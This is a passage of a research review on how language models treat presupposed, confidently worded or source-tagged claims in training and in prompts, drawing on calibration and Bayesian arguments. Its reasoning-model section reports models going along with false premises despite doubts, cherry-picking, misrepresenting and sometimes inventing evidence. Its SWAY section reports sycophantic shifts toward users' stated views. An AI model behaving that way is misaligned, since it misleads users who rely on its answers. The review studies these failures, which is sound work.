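Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, one of which concerns the gradient. After the first stage, the weight changes from reading a definition were closer in direction to those from reading the matching answers when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. Learning a definition with the reliable tag therefore also helped the model learn the answers. As this explanation predicts, the effect weakened when the model processed more documents before each update, but the model's overall performance also fell.

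The other possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to retrieve mainly the reliable kind. If so, it does not seem to look up the tag when it answers, since a linear probe on its activations could not recover which tag an alias had carried in training.

The researchers also replaced the tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias when the definition used "is", but no better at answering questions about that person, such as which country they lived in. Knowing what a tag or phrase means may therefore not be enough for a model to learn differently from the text that follows it. The model may also need examples in which other documents confirm or contradict claims made with it. This could partly explain why warnings fail, since the documents that carry them usually agree with one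 another about the false claim.

### Newspapers, novels and bad spelling

The experiment gave the tags their role. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary pretraining had already given models preferences of this kind. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. To compare two styles, they put one set into five biographies in one style and the other set into five in the other style. For example, a newspaper-style biography says Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012, while a novel-style one uses the phrase "Once upon a time" and says she was born in Paris in 1803.

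The researchers finetuned Llama 2 7B on all the biographies together. They then compared short, plain statements of the two versions, such as "Olivia Hamilton was born at Paris, France". The preference score for style A over style B is

Pr(A, B) = (1/N) × Σ 1[p(s_A) > p(s_B)],

where N is the number of pairs of statements, and p(s_A) and p(s_B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the version from each style. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the version from style A is more probable and 0 otherwise. A score of 50% means no preference. The score ignores how large the difference in probability is, so even a high score could reflect many slight leanings.

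| Style A over style B | Birth date | Employer | Average of all five details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1% | 55.0% | 63.9% |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 74.5% | 54.0% | 59.5% |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
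| Social media over novel | 52.9% | 45.8% | 50.2% |

The model favoured the more formal styles, but birth dates account for much of the difference. Without them, the average preference for newspapers over social media would fall from 60.7% to 56.5%. The model still preferred the newspaper version when Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, with an average score of 64.8%.

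Three other models showed similar preferences, including two Chinese models tested in Chinese. Scores for preferring newspapers over social media ranged from 57.2% to 77.3% and rose with model size within the Pythia family. Models also learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles when there was no conflict.

These results alone don't show that the model learned to distrust novels. A date may be harder to extract from "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803" than from a plain news report, even if the model trusts both equally. The templates could also differ in how often they put the name before the detail, which matters because models learn facts mainly in the direction the text states them.

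### Agreement with the majority

Li and colleagues propose that models favour text with features common in texts that agree with each other. If newspapers usually match what other texts say and novels usually don't, a model could learn to give more weight to newspaper style. To test this, the researchers began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper, so that the model couldn't have learned anything about the source beforehand. The newspapers fell into two groups, which gave conflicting details about the same people.

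For some of the people, the training data also included neutral biographies that supported one group or the other. For the rest, the model saw only the two conflicting accounts. The researchers measured the model's preference on this second set, where neither account had a majority.

When the neutral biographies supported the two groups equally, the score stayed near 50%. The more they favoured one group, the more the model preferred that group's claims about the other people too. The model could also learn a less obvious signal in another version, where every biography cited "Global News" and the only difference was whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

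The same method removed the preference for newspapers over novels when the neutral biographies supported both styles equally, and reversed it when they supported the novels by nine to one. Differences in how easy the styles are to learn from can't fully explain this, because the styles had not changed. These results don't prove that the original preference came from agreement during pretraining, which Li and colleagues did not test because of the cost.

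Sources can also agree on something false. In Li and colleagues' experiments, neither version of an invented person's life was true, and the model followed whichever source had more support. If newspapers all repeated the same mistake, a model that worked this way would learn to trust newspapers on that point and perhaps on others.

### Later evidence

Later studies have tested parts of this account. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The main measure was

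share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(false) over every possible error).

A model that just reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. If the errors varied, comparing the correct solution with a single error would be misleading, because the model would spread the other half of the probability over many wrong answers and the correct one would win almost every comparison. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4% of these comparisons, although its share was only 59.0%. Li and colleagues' score largely avoids this problem because each style gave only one version of each detail.

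The 59.0% was for random errors. When the errors all followed a single false rule, the correct solutions' share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when both solutions were the same length. The pattern was similar in models with up to three billion parameters. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% followed it, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. Krestnikov found one exception. When the false rule altered only the first multiplication in each solution, some probability shifted from the false answer to the correct one.

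These models learned nothing about sources or wording, so the study does not test whether a phrase can signal reliability. It does support the view that a false claim can persist when texts repeat it consistently. If every text that says "of course" gives the same wrong temperature for baking cakes, the errors will not cancel out as random errors partly do.

Other work shows that models can use information about a document's origin during pretraining. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that putting a page's web address before its text improved the model's performance on later tests. The site's name and the rest of the address both helped. The opening "https://" received most of the model's attention but did not account for the gain. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a related result by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, whose models memorised invented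 biographies better when a special token distinguished them from unrelated text. Neither better performance nor better memory shows that a model trusts a source more, and an address also indicates a page's topic.

Models seem to use reliability less when the competing claims are in a prompt. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers hardly any more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. The correlation between these changes and a source's reliability was 0.03, compared with 0.07 for its popularity. When the models first had to rate each source, their changes correlated much more strongly with their own ratings (0.46) than with the sources' actual reliability (0.09), so one problem was that they misjudged the sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that a source's characteristics affect which of two conflicting claims a model accepts.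 But models' stated preferences often differed from their behavior, and the researchers had to train them not to be swayed by repetition.

### What this predicts for "of course" and "realise"

If agreement drives these preferences, the effect of "of course" should depend on how writers use it. Suppose two texts disagree about the temperature for baking cakes, and only one introduces its figure with "of course". Let a be the proportion of claims with "of course" that agree with the rest of the corpus, and b the proportion of plain claims that do. If exactly one of the two texts agrees with the corpus, and the two are otherwise independent, the probability that it is the one with "of course" is

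a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

With invented values of 90% for a and 80% for b, this gives a probability of 69%, so a model should favour the text with "of course". If writers use the phrase mainly for claims that others dispute, a might be only 70%. The probability then falls to 37%, so the model should favour the plain text.

Either pattern is plausible. Writers often say "of course" about things that nobody doubts, but they also use it to make a weak point seem settled. Similarly, most claims that writers presuppose are uncontroversial, but according to the Stanford University handout on presupposition, speakers sometimes presuppose a claim to signal that it isn't up for debate. Conspiracy theorists often use sentences such as "Most people don't realise that the moon landings were staged". A model might therefore learn to treat "most beginners realise" as a sign of reliable text and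 "most people don't realise" as a sign of unreliable text, although both presuppose the clause that follows. A widespread misconception poses a different problem. If most texts repeat it, "as everyone knows" will reliably indicate what the corpus says, but not what is true.

It is not known how often claims with these markers agree with the rest of a training corpus. The closest evidence is in *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), which counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help often wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those who replied used "I think"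 to be polite. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%", 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

These counts show where people use such phrases, but not whether the claims are true. Also, "I'm sure" is not a consensus marker, since it expresses one person's confidence, not what others accept. Still, the counts give us reason not to assume that confident wording is more common in reliable text.

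Zhou and colleagues also found that confident wording made models less accurate. They followed each trivia question with the start of an answer, such as "I think it's…" or "We realize it's…", for the model to complete. On average, GPT-3 was right 40% of the time after expressions of certainty and 47% after expressions of uncertainty. Accuracy was particularly low after factive verbs. On questions about capital cities, it was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrases. The gap was smaller for GPT-4 on one set of trivia questions, with 77.1% accuracy after factive verbs and 82.1% after other wording. If models had learned that whatever follows "realize" is especially likely to be true, the word should have raised accuracy. But people seldom answer a trivia question with "We realize it's", so the result may not apply to more natural sentences.

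Newer models also don't always respond to such words as their meanings suggest. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), adding "possibly" to a statement generally brought models' confidence closer to their accuracy. But adding "certainly" also made two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models less overconfident, even though the word suggests more confidence.

All of these results about certainty wording come from prompts. Nobody seems to have published a training experiment that compares how much models learn from claims with and without "of course" or "as everyone knows". Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their effect persisted when each tag came before "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra". This wording suggests a consensus, but it followed both the reliable and the unreliable tag, so the comparison doesn't measure the wording's effect. The null result for named authorities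 in *Believe It or Not* doesn't settle the question either, because those documents never contradicted one another.

Li and colleagues' method would suit the missing experiment. One set of texts could say "As everyone knows, Olivia Hamilton was born in Paris", and another "Olivia Hamilton was born in Toronto". If the model consistently preferred one wording across many such people, with no other biographies supporting either city, that would suggest pretraining had already taught it how much weight to give the phrase. To test presupposition, the texts could say that her colleagues "realise" or "suspect" that she was born in a particular city. The researchers could then add neutral biographies of other people that mostly contradicted the "realise" texts about them, to see whether the model learned to give that word less weight.

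Any such experiment would also need to control where the marker appears. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the tag after the person's name, it no longer affected the model's answers to direct questions. Li and colleagues found that a model's internal representations separated the two groups of newspapers only when the newspaper's name came at the start of the biography. In "Cakes are baked at 450°F, of course", the model predicts the temperature before it reaches "of course", whereas "realise" normally comes before the claim it presupposes.

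## How do models respond when a prompt takes a false claim for granted?

Prompting a model with a false presupposition doesn't update its weights, so tests of this kind show how framing affects a model that has already been trained. The same framing could have a different effect during training.

When a model accepts a false premise, researchers can rule out ignorance by asking about the fact separately. If the model answers correctly, they find it much harder to tell whether it failed to check the premise or detected the mistake and went along with the user anyway.

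### Nineteen ways to express a falsehood

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared an unusually wide range of wordings. They took 3,458 simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, swapped in a wrong answer, and expressed each false claim in 19 forms, which made 65,702 statements. Some forms change the grammar, as in "Remember that London is the capital of France". Others name a source, express more or less certainty, or change the tone. The 18 models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and had between 1 and 30 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were instruction-tuned. The test worked as follows:

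1. Ask the model whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is, with no false statement in the prompt. Drop the item if either answer is wrong.
2. Put the false statement in front of each question and ask again.
3. Count the model as following the context if it now says "no" to Paris and "yes" to London.
4. Count it as following its memory if it says "yes" to Paris and "no" to London, and leave out any other combination.

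The context-following rate is

CFR = C / (C + M),

where C is the number of items on which the model followed the false statement and M is the number on which it kept to what it knew. If a model follows the statement on 60 items out of 100, keeps to the fact on 20 and contradicts itself on the rest, its rate is 60/80, or 75%.

Du and colleagues ranked the forms by persuasiveness and checked which ones differed from a random order across all the models. Commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority persuaded models more than chance would predict. The authorities included Wikipedia, the White House and "a random guy on the street". Weak wording such as "might be" persuaded models less than chance would predict.

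In July 2026, Du and colleagues revised the paper and left out two models that had learned too few of the facts. The more persuasive forms now also included formal language, suppositions and the tone adults use with children. The less persuasive forms now included counterfactuals, questions and reports of someone else's belief, as well as weak wording.

In both versions, background statements (which the paper calls "not at-issue") and plain statements are in neither group. The experiment therefore gives no sign that models accept a false claim more readily when it is in the background. It can't rule out a modest difference, because the test compares each form with a random ranking, not with the plain statement.

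The background form may not test presupposition. Its sample template produces sentences like "London, the capital of France, contains Buckingham Palace". Here "the capital of France" is an appositive, which many linguists do not class as a presupposition. The sentence also adds a true fact about London, which might cue the model to place London in England. The paper gives a clearer example of a presupposition in a question about whether the Queen cheered because London is the capital of France.

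Some of the commands contain real presupposition triggers. "Remember" and "forget" are factive verbs, so "Don't forget that the capital of France is London" takes the false claim for granted. Commands were among the most persuasive forms in both versions of the paper. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" uses a non-factive verb, and its form persuaded less than average in the revised version. Factive verbs could explain this difference, but so could the training that teaches instruction-tuned models to do what they are told. The form "Suppose London is the capital of France" supports the second explanation, because suppositions also ranked above average and "suppose" is not factive.

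A high context-following rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model was persuaded. If a prompt says "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital of France, a model that answers "yes" is only doing what the user asked. Even when the prompt states the false claim as fact, the model might take the question to be about the text rather than the world.

Instruction-tuned models generally followed the false statements less than base models did. Larger Llama and Gemma models also followed them less than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned the facts more firmly. Most Qwen3 models followed them often, regardless of size, and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B did so more than its base version.

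### Presuppositions about politicians

Sieker and colleagues studied political misinformation with 1,104 questions they wrote in German, each of which falsely presupposed that a politician had been active at another party's conference. One asked whether the far-right AfD resented the fact that one of its leaders had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The questions used 23 standard presupposition triggers, including "regret", "stop" and "after". Some questions were plain, some were negative and some included "possibly". Seven annotators read the replies because few were a simple "yes" or "no".

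| Model | Rejected the false claim | Unclear | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 6% | 92% |

The plausibility of the event mattered more than the trigger. Half the questions described something normal at a conference, such as giving a speech, and half described something odd, such as a magic show. GPT-4o accepted 18% of the plausible claims and 2% of the odd ones. It also rejected claims less often when they paired parties with similar politics. It rejected 70% of claims that paired the left-wing Die Linke with the centre-left SPD, and 91% of those that paired Die Linke with the AfD. People also accept plausible presuppositions more readily.

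GPT-4o accepted false claims most often after factive verbs (14%) and least often after quantifiers (4%), but after Sieker and colleagues controlled for the other factors, the type of trigger had no significant overall effect on whether GPT-4o or Llama accepted or rejected a claim. Llama rejected 21% of the claims in plain questions but only 9% in questions with "possibly", while adding "possibly" made no difference for GPT-4o.

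These results show that a model can accept a quite unlikely presupposition. They don't show that presupposing the claim made the model more likely to accept it, because the experiment had no version that stated outright that the politician had attended the conference. The experiment also didn't test what the models had already learned about the facts. Training text probably contains no statement that a particular politician did *not* give a speech at a particular conference, so a model has to rely on what usually happens. That may be why plausibility had such a large effect. A false baking temperature would be a different kind of test, because the correct one appears many times in training text.

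### Does reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it answers can examine the premise first. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps, using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim into five prompts, each treating it as more settled than the last, and another language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim. The table adapts their sample prompts to the cake claim and shows how often four models contradicted false claims with reasoning switched on.

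| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3 32B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you verify whether cakes are baked at 450°F?" | 79% | 79% | 79% | 84% |
| "It has come to my attention that cakes are baked at 450°F. Can you tell me more?" | 69% | 71% | 71% | 79% |
| "It is widely accepted that cakes are baked at 450°F. Can you provide further evidence?" | 63% | 68% | 67% | 76% |
| "I have found credible sources stating that cakes are baked at 450°F. Could you help me write an article confirming this?" | 50% | 61% | 61% | 70% |
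| "Compile a report confirming that cakes are baked at 450°F." | 30% | 53% | 63% | 59% |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model, but models still contradicted fewer false claims when the wording was stronger. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted 83% of false claims after the neutral question and 45% after the demand for a report. Stronger wording also made most models agree more with true claims. With reasoning, Gemini's accuracy on true claims rose from 80% to 91% between the first prompt and the last.

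Even when the question was neutral, between 16% and 21% of false claims went uncontradicted. The model would therefore have got some of the failed cases in the later rows wrong anyway.

The last two prompts also ask for support for a claim rather than information about it. Someone who requests an article confirming a claim wants an argument for it, and a model may supply one just as it would write one side of a debate. The first three prompts all ask for information, so comparing them gives a better measure of the effect of wording. Across those three, the share of false claims that the four models contradicted fell by 8 to 15 percentage points.

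Most of that fall came between the neutral question and "It has come to my attention". The further drop with "It is widely accepted" was only 3 to 5 points, so a claim of consensus may add little once the user has shown that they believe something. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of the quoted phrases, because the sample prompts also differ in what they request, and a language model told to vary the phrasing wrote most of the actual prompts.

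To find out why reasoning did not help more, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. It then usually made small errors as it collected evidence for the claim, and built on them until it reached a confident but wrong conclusion. In 43% of the replies, the model chose favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts in its reasoning. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

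In many cases, these models seem to have had some doubts but gone along with the user anyway. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that a model may treat agreement as what the user wants. They add that a reasoning model can often detect a mistake in a mathematical argument and backtrack, but gets weaker signals that an assumed fact is wrong. Reasoning also made the models less likely to remain neutral, so they tended to sound more certain when they were wrong.

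### Questions that people really ask

Researchers wrote or generated most of these prompts, often with falsehoods that are easy to recognise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) instead uses a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them contain a false presupposition. The paper took 500 questions with a false presupposition and 500 without one, and tested whether five models were less confident in their answers when the premise was false.

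The models' confidence was little or no better than guessing at separating questions with sound premises from questions with faulty ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound worked slightly better for most of them, and the best AUROC was 0.67. Even then, Qwen2.5 7B gave the sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and the faulty ones 0.84.

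A developer therefore can't rely on a model's hesitation to reveal a bad premise. Some of the false presuppositions may have been misconceptions that the models shared, in which case nothing would have made them hesitate. Making a model check every premise makes it worse at answering ordinary questions if it checks poorly, according to *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026).

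### Correcting a belief when nobody asked

Models can also make the opposite mistake and dispute a false claim when its truth is irrelevant. If a user says "I believe that cakes are baked at 450°F" and then asks "Do I believe that cakes are baked at 450°F?", the correct answer is "yes". The question is only about the user's belief, and because "believe" is not factive, it doesn't presuppose that the temperature is right.

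*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can distinguish belief from knowledge and fact. The 2025 version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o correctly confirmed that users held a belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

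Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, argue that this weakness depends on the verb. They gave ten open-weight models the same 1,000 claims, half true and half false, with 18 expressions in place of "believe". On average, accuracy was higher on true claims than on false ones by 28 points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt", it was 14 points lower on true claims.

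Nguyen and Salim argue that models check whether the claim is true instead of tracking what the user believes. A model that does this answers "no" because cakes are not baked at 450°F, as if the user had asked whether the claim was true. The same confusion explains the reversal for "seriously doubt". If a user doubts a true claim, the model wrongly denies that the user doubts it, because the claim is true.

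To test this, Nguyen and Salim had another model classify 9,000 written explanations. About 43% included a check of the fact. When the claim was false, only 25% of the explanations with a check led to the right answer, compared with 76% of those without one. Since the wording of a prompt could affect both the explanation and the answer, the researchers also changed the instructions directly. The table shows the models' average accuracy on false claims.

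| Expression | No extra instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" (average) | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

The models could therefore do the task much better than their first answers suggested. The instruction not to check facts also repeated that the question was about the user's stated belief, and part of the gain may come from that repetition. Either way, the experiment supports the view that the models misinterpreted the question and did not simply lack the ability to represent a false belief.

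The result for "vaguely remember" has another possible explanation. "Remember" is normally factive, so strictly speaking, a person can't remember that cakes are baked at 450°F if they aren't. Nguyen and Salim always counted "yes" as correct, but a model might have answered "no" because the presupposed claim was false. Factivity can't explain the whole pattern, because "am certain" is not factive and had almost the same gap. Models also seem to check the claim when the user expresses strong certainty. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims was at least 73% for every stated confidence level from 0% to 80%, but fell sharply when the user was "100% confident".

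The researchers also tried to reduce fact-checking inside the models by making them attend less to the claim while writing their answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of false beliefs that the model confirmed from 59% to 71%. Its ability to identify the same kind of claim as false barely changed, so the model had not just become more inclined to say "yes". The method gave no clear benefit in the other nine models.

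Models also differed greatly. When prompts used "believe", Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs, while the newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed only 33%. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

Models often correct a false belief when asked only to report it, but let a false presupposition pass. The format of the questions may explain the difference. "Do I believe that cakes are baked at 450°F?" is a yes-or-no question that spells out the whole claim, so a model can easily mistake it for a question about whether the claim is true. "Since cakes are baked at 450°F, how long should mine stay in the oven?" draws attention to the baking time. This explanation would fit the experiments on people, who miss more errors when the error is not the point at issue. But the studies of belief reports and those of false presuppositions used different claims and mostly different models,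 and neither varied the format while keeping the claim the same.

### Pressure without a right answer

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which are among the newest in this line of research. To measure how far a user's stated view changes a model's answer when it adds no evidence, the study used questions with no agreed answer, such as who was at fault in a personal dispute, which of two responses was better, and whether video games make children smarter.

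For each question, they added a remark that favoured one answer, and then a matching remark that opposed it. The score is

S = log₁₀[(p₊ + τ) / (p₋ + τ)],

where p₊ is how often the model gives a chosen answer after a remark in its favour, and p₋ is how often it gives the same answer after a remark against it. The tiny constant τ, one millionth, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the remark made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model gave the answer ten times as often when the user favoured it.

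Most scores were positive. On personal disputes, the averages ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which correspond to rates about 1.3 and 3.3 times as high. Scores generally rose with the certainty of the remark. Commands had the strongest and most consistent effect and questions usually had the weakest, as Du and colleagues also found for false claims.

Some of the largest scores are easy to misread. Mistral scored 5.97 when a confident command told it which of two responses to prefer. Because τ is so small, a score that high is possible only if the model never chose the response after a command against it and chose it about 93% of the time after a command in its favour. This is a very large effect, but the model did not become a million times more likely to agree, and the extreme value inflates Mistral's average.

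The Claude models were usually, but not always, harder to sway. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move away from views the user expressed with great certainty. Claude Opus scored 1.40 under similar pressure, but this fell to 0.02 when the prompt included worked examples of considering the opposite suggestion before answering. Just telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made some of them worse. Every model in the main test had to answer with a single token, so the results don't show how these models behave when they can reason or explain a disagreement.

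Bhalla and Gligorić call their added remarks presuppositions, but many of them, such as "It is probably not the case", are what linguists call assertions. Researchers could still use the method to study presupposition by adding "I'm certain that video games make children smarter" to some prompts and "My sister doesn't realise that video games make children smarter" to others. Each remark would be paired with a matching one for the opposite view. If the second pair changed the answers more than the first, presupposing the claim would have had a stronger effect than confidently asserting it.

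## What should a calibrated model do with claims it is expected to accept?

A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. In training, such a model needs to learn how much to raise its confidence in a claim when a text takes that claim for granted. In conversation, it needs to decide what to say to a user who takes for granted something that may be false. Even when the model has good reason to doubt a premise, it may have no good reason to mention it.

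### How much one text should count

A writer who presupposes that cakes are baked at 450°F gives readers evidence that the writer accepts the figure and expects them to accept it too. Bayes' rule measures how far this evidence supports the claim, p, itself:

odds on p after the text = odds before × P(text presupposes p, if p is true) / P(text presupposes p, if p is false).

The likelihood ratio is how often writers presuppose a claim when it is true, divided by how often they presuppose it when it is false. If they presuppose it in 8% of relevant texts when it is true and in 2% when it is false, the ratio is 4. For a reader who starts undecided, at a probability of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1), one text that presupposes the claim moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

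Those rates might suit reference books, whose writers mostly presuppose what they have good reason to think is settled. Advertisers also presuppose things to persuade, so their rates might be 5% and 4%. The ratio is then 1.25, and one text raises the reader's probability only to 0.56. The table adds two more cases, and all the rates are invented.

| Wording and source | Rate if p is true | Rate if p is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after one text |
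|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposed in a reference book | 8% | 2% | 4 | 0.80 |
| Stated outright in a reference book | 6% | 3% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Presupposed in an advertisement | 5% | 4% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| "Most people don't realise that…" on a conspiracy forum | 1% | 3% | 0.33 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a presupposition in a reference book is better evidence than a plain statement in it, perhaps because authors spell out what is new or disputed and presuppose the rest. With some other rates, the plain statement would be better evidence, so a model can't judge how much to trust a presupposed claim from grammar alone.

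The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. A model that has read thousands of recipes might give 450°F a probability of 0.001, and the same reference book, with its ratio of 4, would raise that to only 0.004. A novice and a pastry chef can therefore both respond rationally to the same sentence and reach very different probabilities.

Relevant texts that don't presuppose the claim are weak evidence against it. Suppose the reader reads 100 relevant texts from the reference shelf, and five of them presuppose the claim. Each of the five multiplies the odds by 4, but each of the other 95 multiplies them by 0.92/0.98, or about 0.94. The reader ends with a probability of 0.72, lower than after one presupposing text alone. Next-word training has no direct equivalent of this correction. Training on a page about cakes that never mentions a temperature does little to make the model less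 likely to predict "450°F".

The reader also has to consider whether texts copy one another. Ten independent reference texts with a ratio of 4 would raise the odds to more than a million to one, and even ten independent advertisements would raise the reader's probability to 0.90. But if nine of the ten reference texts copy the tenth, they add no evidence, and the reader should stay at 0.8. Training tends to count the copies separately, because each one is another document on which the model can lower its loss by predicting "450°F". Developers often remove near-identical pages before pretraining, but ten writers' paraphrases of the same mistaken cookbook are much harder to spot.

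### Evidence that people agree

Suppose that writers who accept the claim presuppose it in 10% of relevant texts, and that other writers never do. If 80% of writers accept the claim when it is true and 20% accept it when it is false, multiplying each share by 10% gives the rates of 8% and 2%.

On these assumptions, a single text makes it certain that its author accepts the claim, but raises the probability that the claim is true only to 0.8. The 10% cancels out of the ratio, so the result depends on how much more often writers accept the claim when it is true than when it is false. For a popular misconception, 80% might accept it if it were true and 70% if it were false. A text that presupposes it would still make its author's acceptance certain, but would raise an undecided reader's probability only to 0.53.

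More texts may not help, because writers in the same field learn from the same teachers and books. Suppose a field comes to accept 90% of the true claims of some kind and 30% of the false ones. Even if a thousand texts left no doubt that the field accepts a claim, the likelihood ratio for its truth would still be 0.9/0.3, or 3. A reader who started with a probability of 0.5 could not get past 0.75 by finding more texts.

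Going above 0.75 requires a different kind of evidence, such as a measurement or a report from someone who had a reason to check. Widespread acceptance of a baking temperature is good evidence that it works, because a wrong temperature burns the cake and readers complain. A false story about a historical figure can spread for centuries without causing any problem that would expose the error.

A calibrated model would assign a probability near 1 that writers in the field accept the claim and a separate probability of 0.75 that it is true. Training on text prediction rewards the first estimate directly, but rewards the second only where the truth affects what people write. Researchers who look for a representation of truth inside a model therefore have to check that they haven't found a representation of how widely claims are accepted.

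### Presupposing in order to persuade

Philosophers who study propaganda and hate speech have paid particular attention to presuppositions that speakers choose for effect. Rae Langton discusses the remark "Even George could win". The speaker asserts that George could win and presupposes that he is an unlikely winner. Someone who replies "No, he couldn't" disputes the assertion but leaves the insult unchallenged. Langton argues that hearers can block the presupposition by making it explicit, for example by asking "What do you mean, *even* George?"

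Jason Stanley makes a related argument about political speech. Speakers present their main point for the audience to accept or reject, but what they convey in the background enters the common ground without being presented that way. Propagandists can use this to spread claims that an audience might reject if it considered them openly.

Strategic writers presuppose false claims more often than honest ones do, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Readers who trusted presuppositions more than statements would worsen this by giving persuaders a reason to presuppose more. Presupposition can remain good evidence only where something discourages writers from presupposing false claims, such as an editor or a reputation worth keeping. A model could in principle learn different rates for different kinds of text, much as models have learned to favour some tags and styles, but persuaders can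 imitate the style of a reference book.

Langton's remedy of challenging a presupposition requires a conversation. A model can challenge what a user presupposes, but it can't do the same with a cookbook it is training on, although other texts in the training data may include such a challenge.

### How a model should revise what it believes

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) uses a Bayesian standard to examine how well language models revise their beliefs. It studies model editing, in which researchers change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular prompt, such as "London" after "The Space Needle is in".

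Hase and colleagues criticize model editing partly because each edit arrives without context. A person told that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so and on what evidence, and might need the earlier conversation to work out what the speaker meant. The model gets only the prompt and the new answer, so it is unclear whether a rational model should accept the change. Researchers generally count an edit as a success if the model adopts it, but a public chatbot will meet users who try to convince it of false things, and it should sometimes resist them. Hase and colleagues argue that the editing problem has no clear solution until researchers say whether they want a model that adopts the changes it is given or one that sometimes resists them.

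To make the standard exact, they built an artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They generated 204 million tokens of simple, partly unreliable sentences about it and trained a small model with 83 million parameters on them. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. For a basic fact, it gives an answer o the probability

p(o) = (1 + n) / (K + N),

where n is the number of sentences that give that answer, N is the number that give any answer to the same question, and K is the number of possible answers.

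The formula shows why one text should barely change a model's belief in a settled fact, such as the baking temperature for a cake. Suppose there are ten possible temperatures and 200 sentences give 350°F. One new sentence giving 450°F raises the probability of that answer to 2/211, or about 1%. Reaching 95% would take about 3,970 such sentences. Hase and colleagues therefore gave each edit a weight representing how many observations the new fact was worth. One could likewise give a presupposition more or less weight than a plain statement, depending on the source.

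The formula counts every sentence as a separate observation. That is correct in the artificial world, where the researchers drew the sentences independently, but on the web it would count ten copies of one sentence as ten independent observations.

Some facts in this world made others more likely. In one test, the researchers changed the university that a writer named Grace Stone Coates had attended. According to the Bayesian model, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but did not infer the new occupation. It also did not accept the sentence about her new university when "is true" was added at the end.

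The language model always answered the edited questions correctly. But when an edit should also have changed the answer to a second question, the model's agreement with the Bayesian model on that answer fell from 97% before the edit to 1% afterwards.

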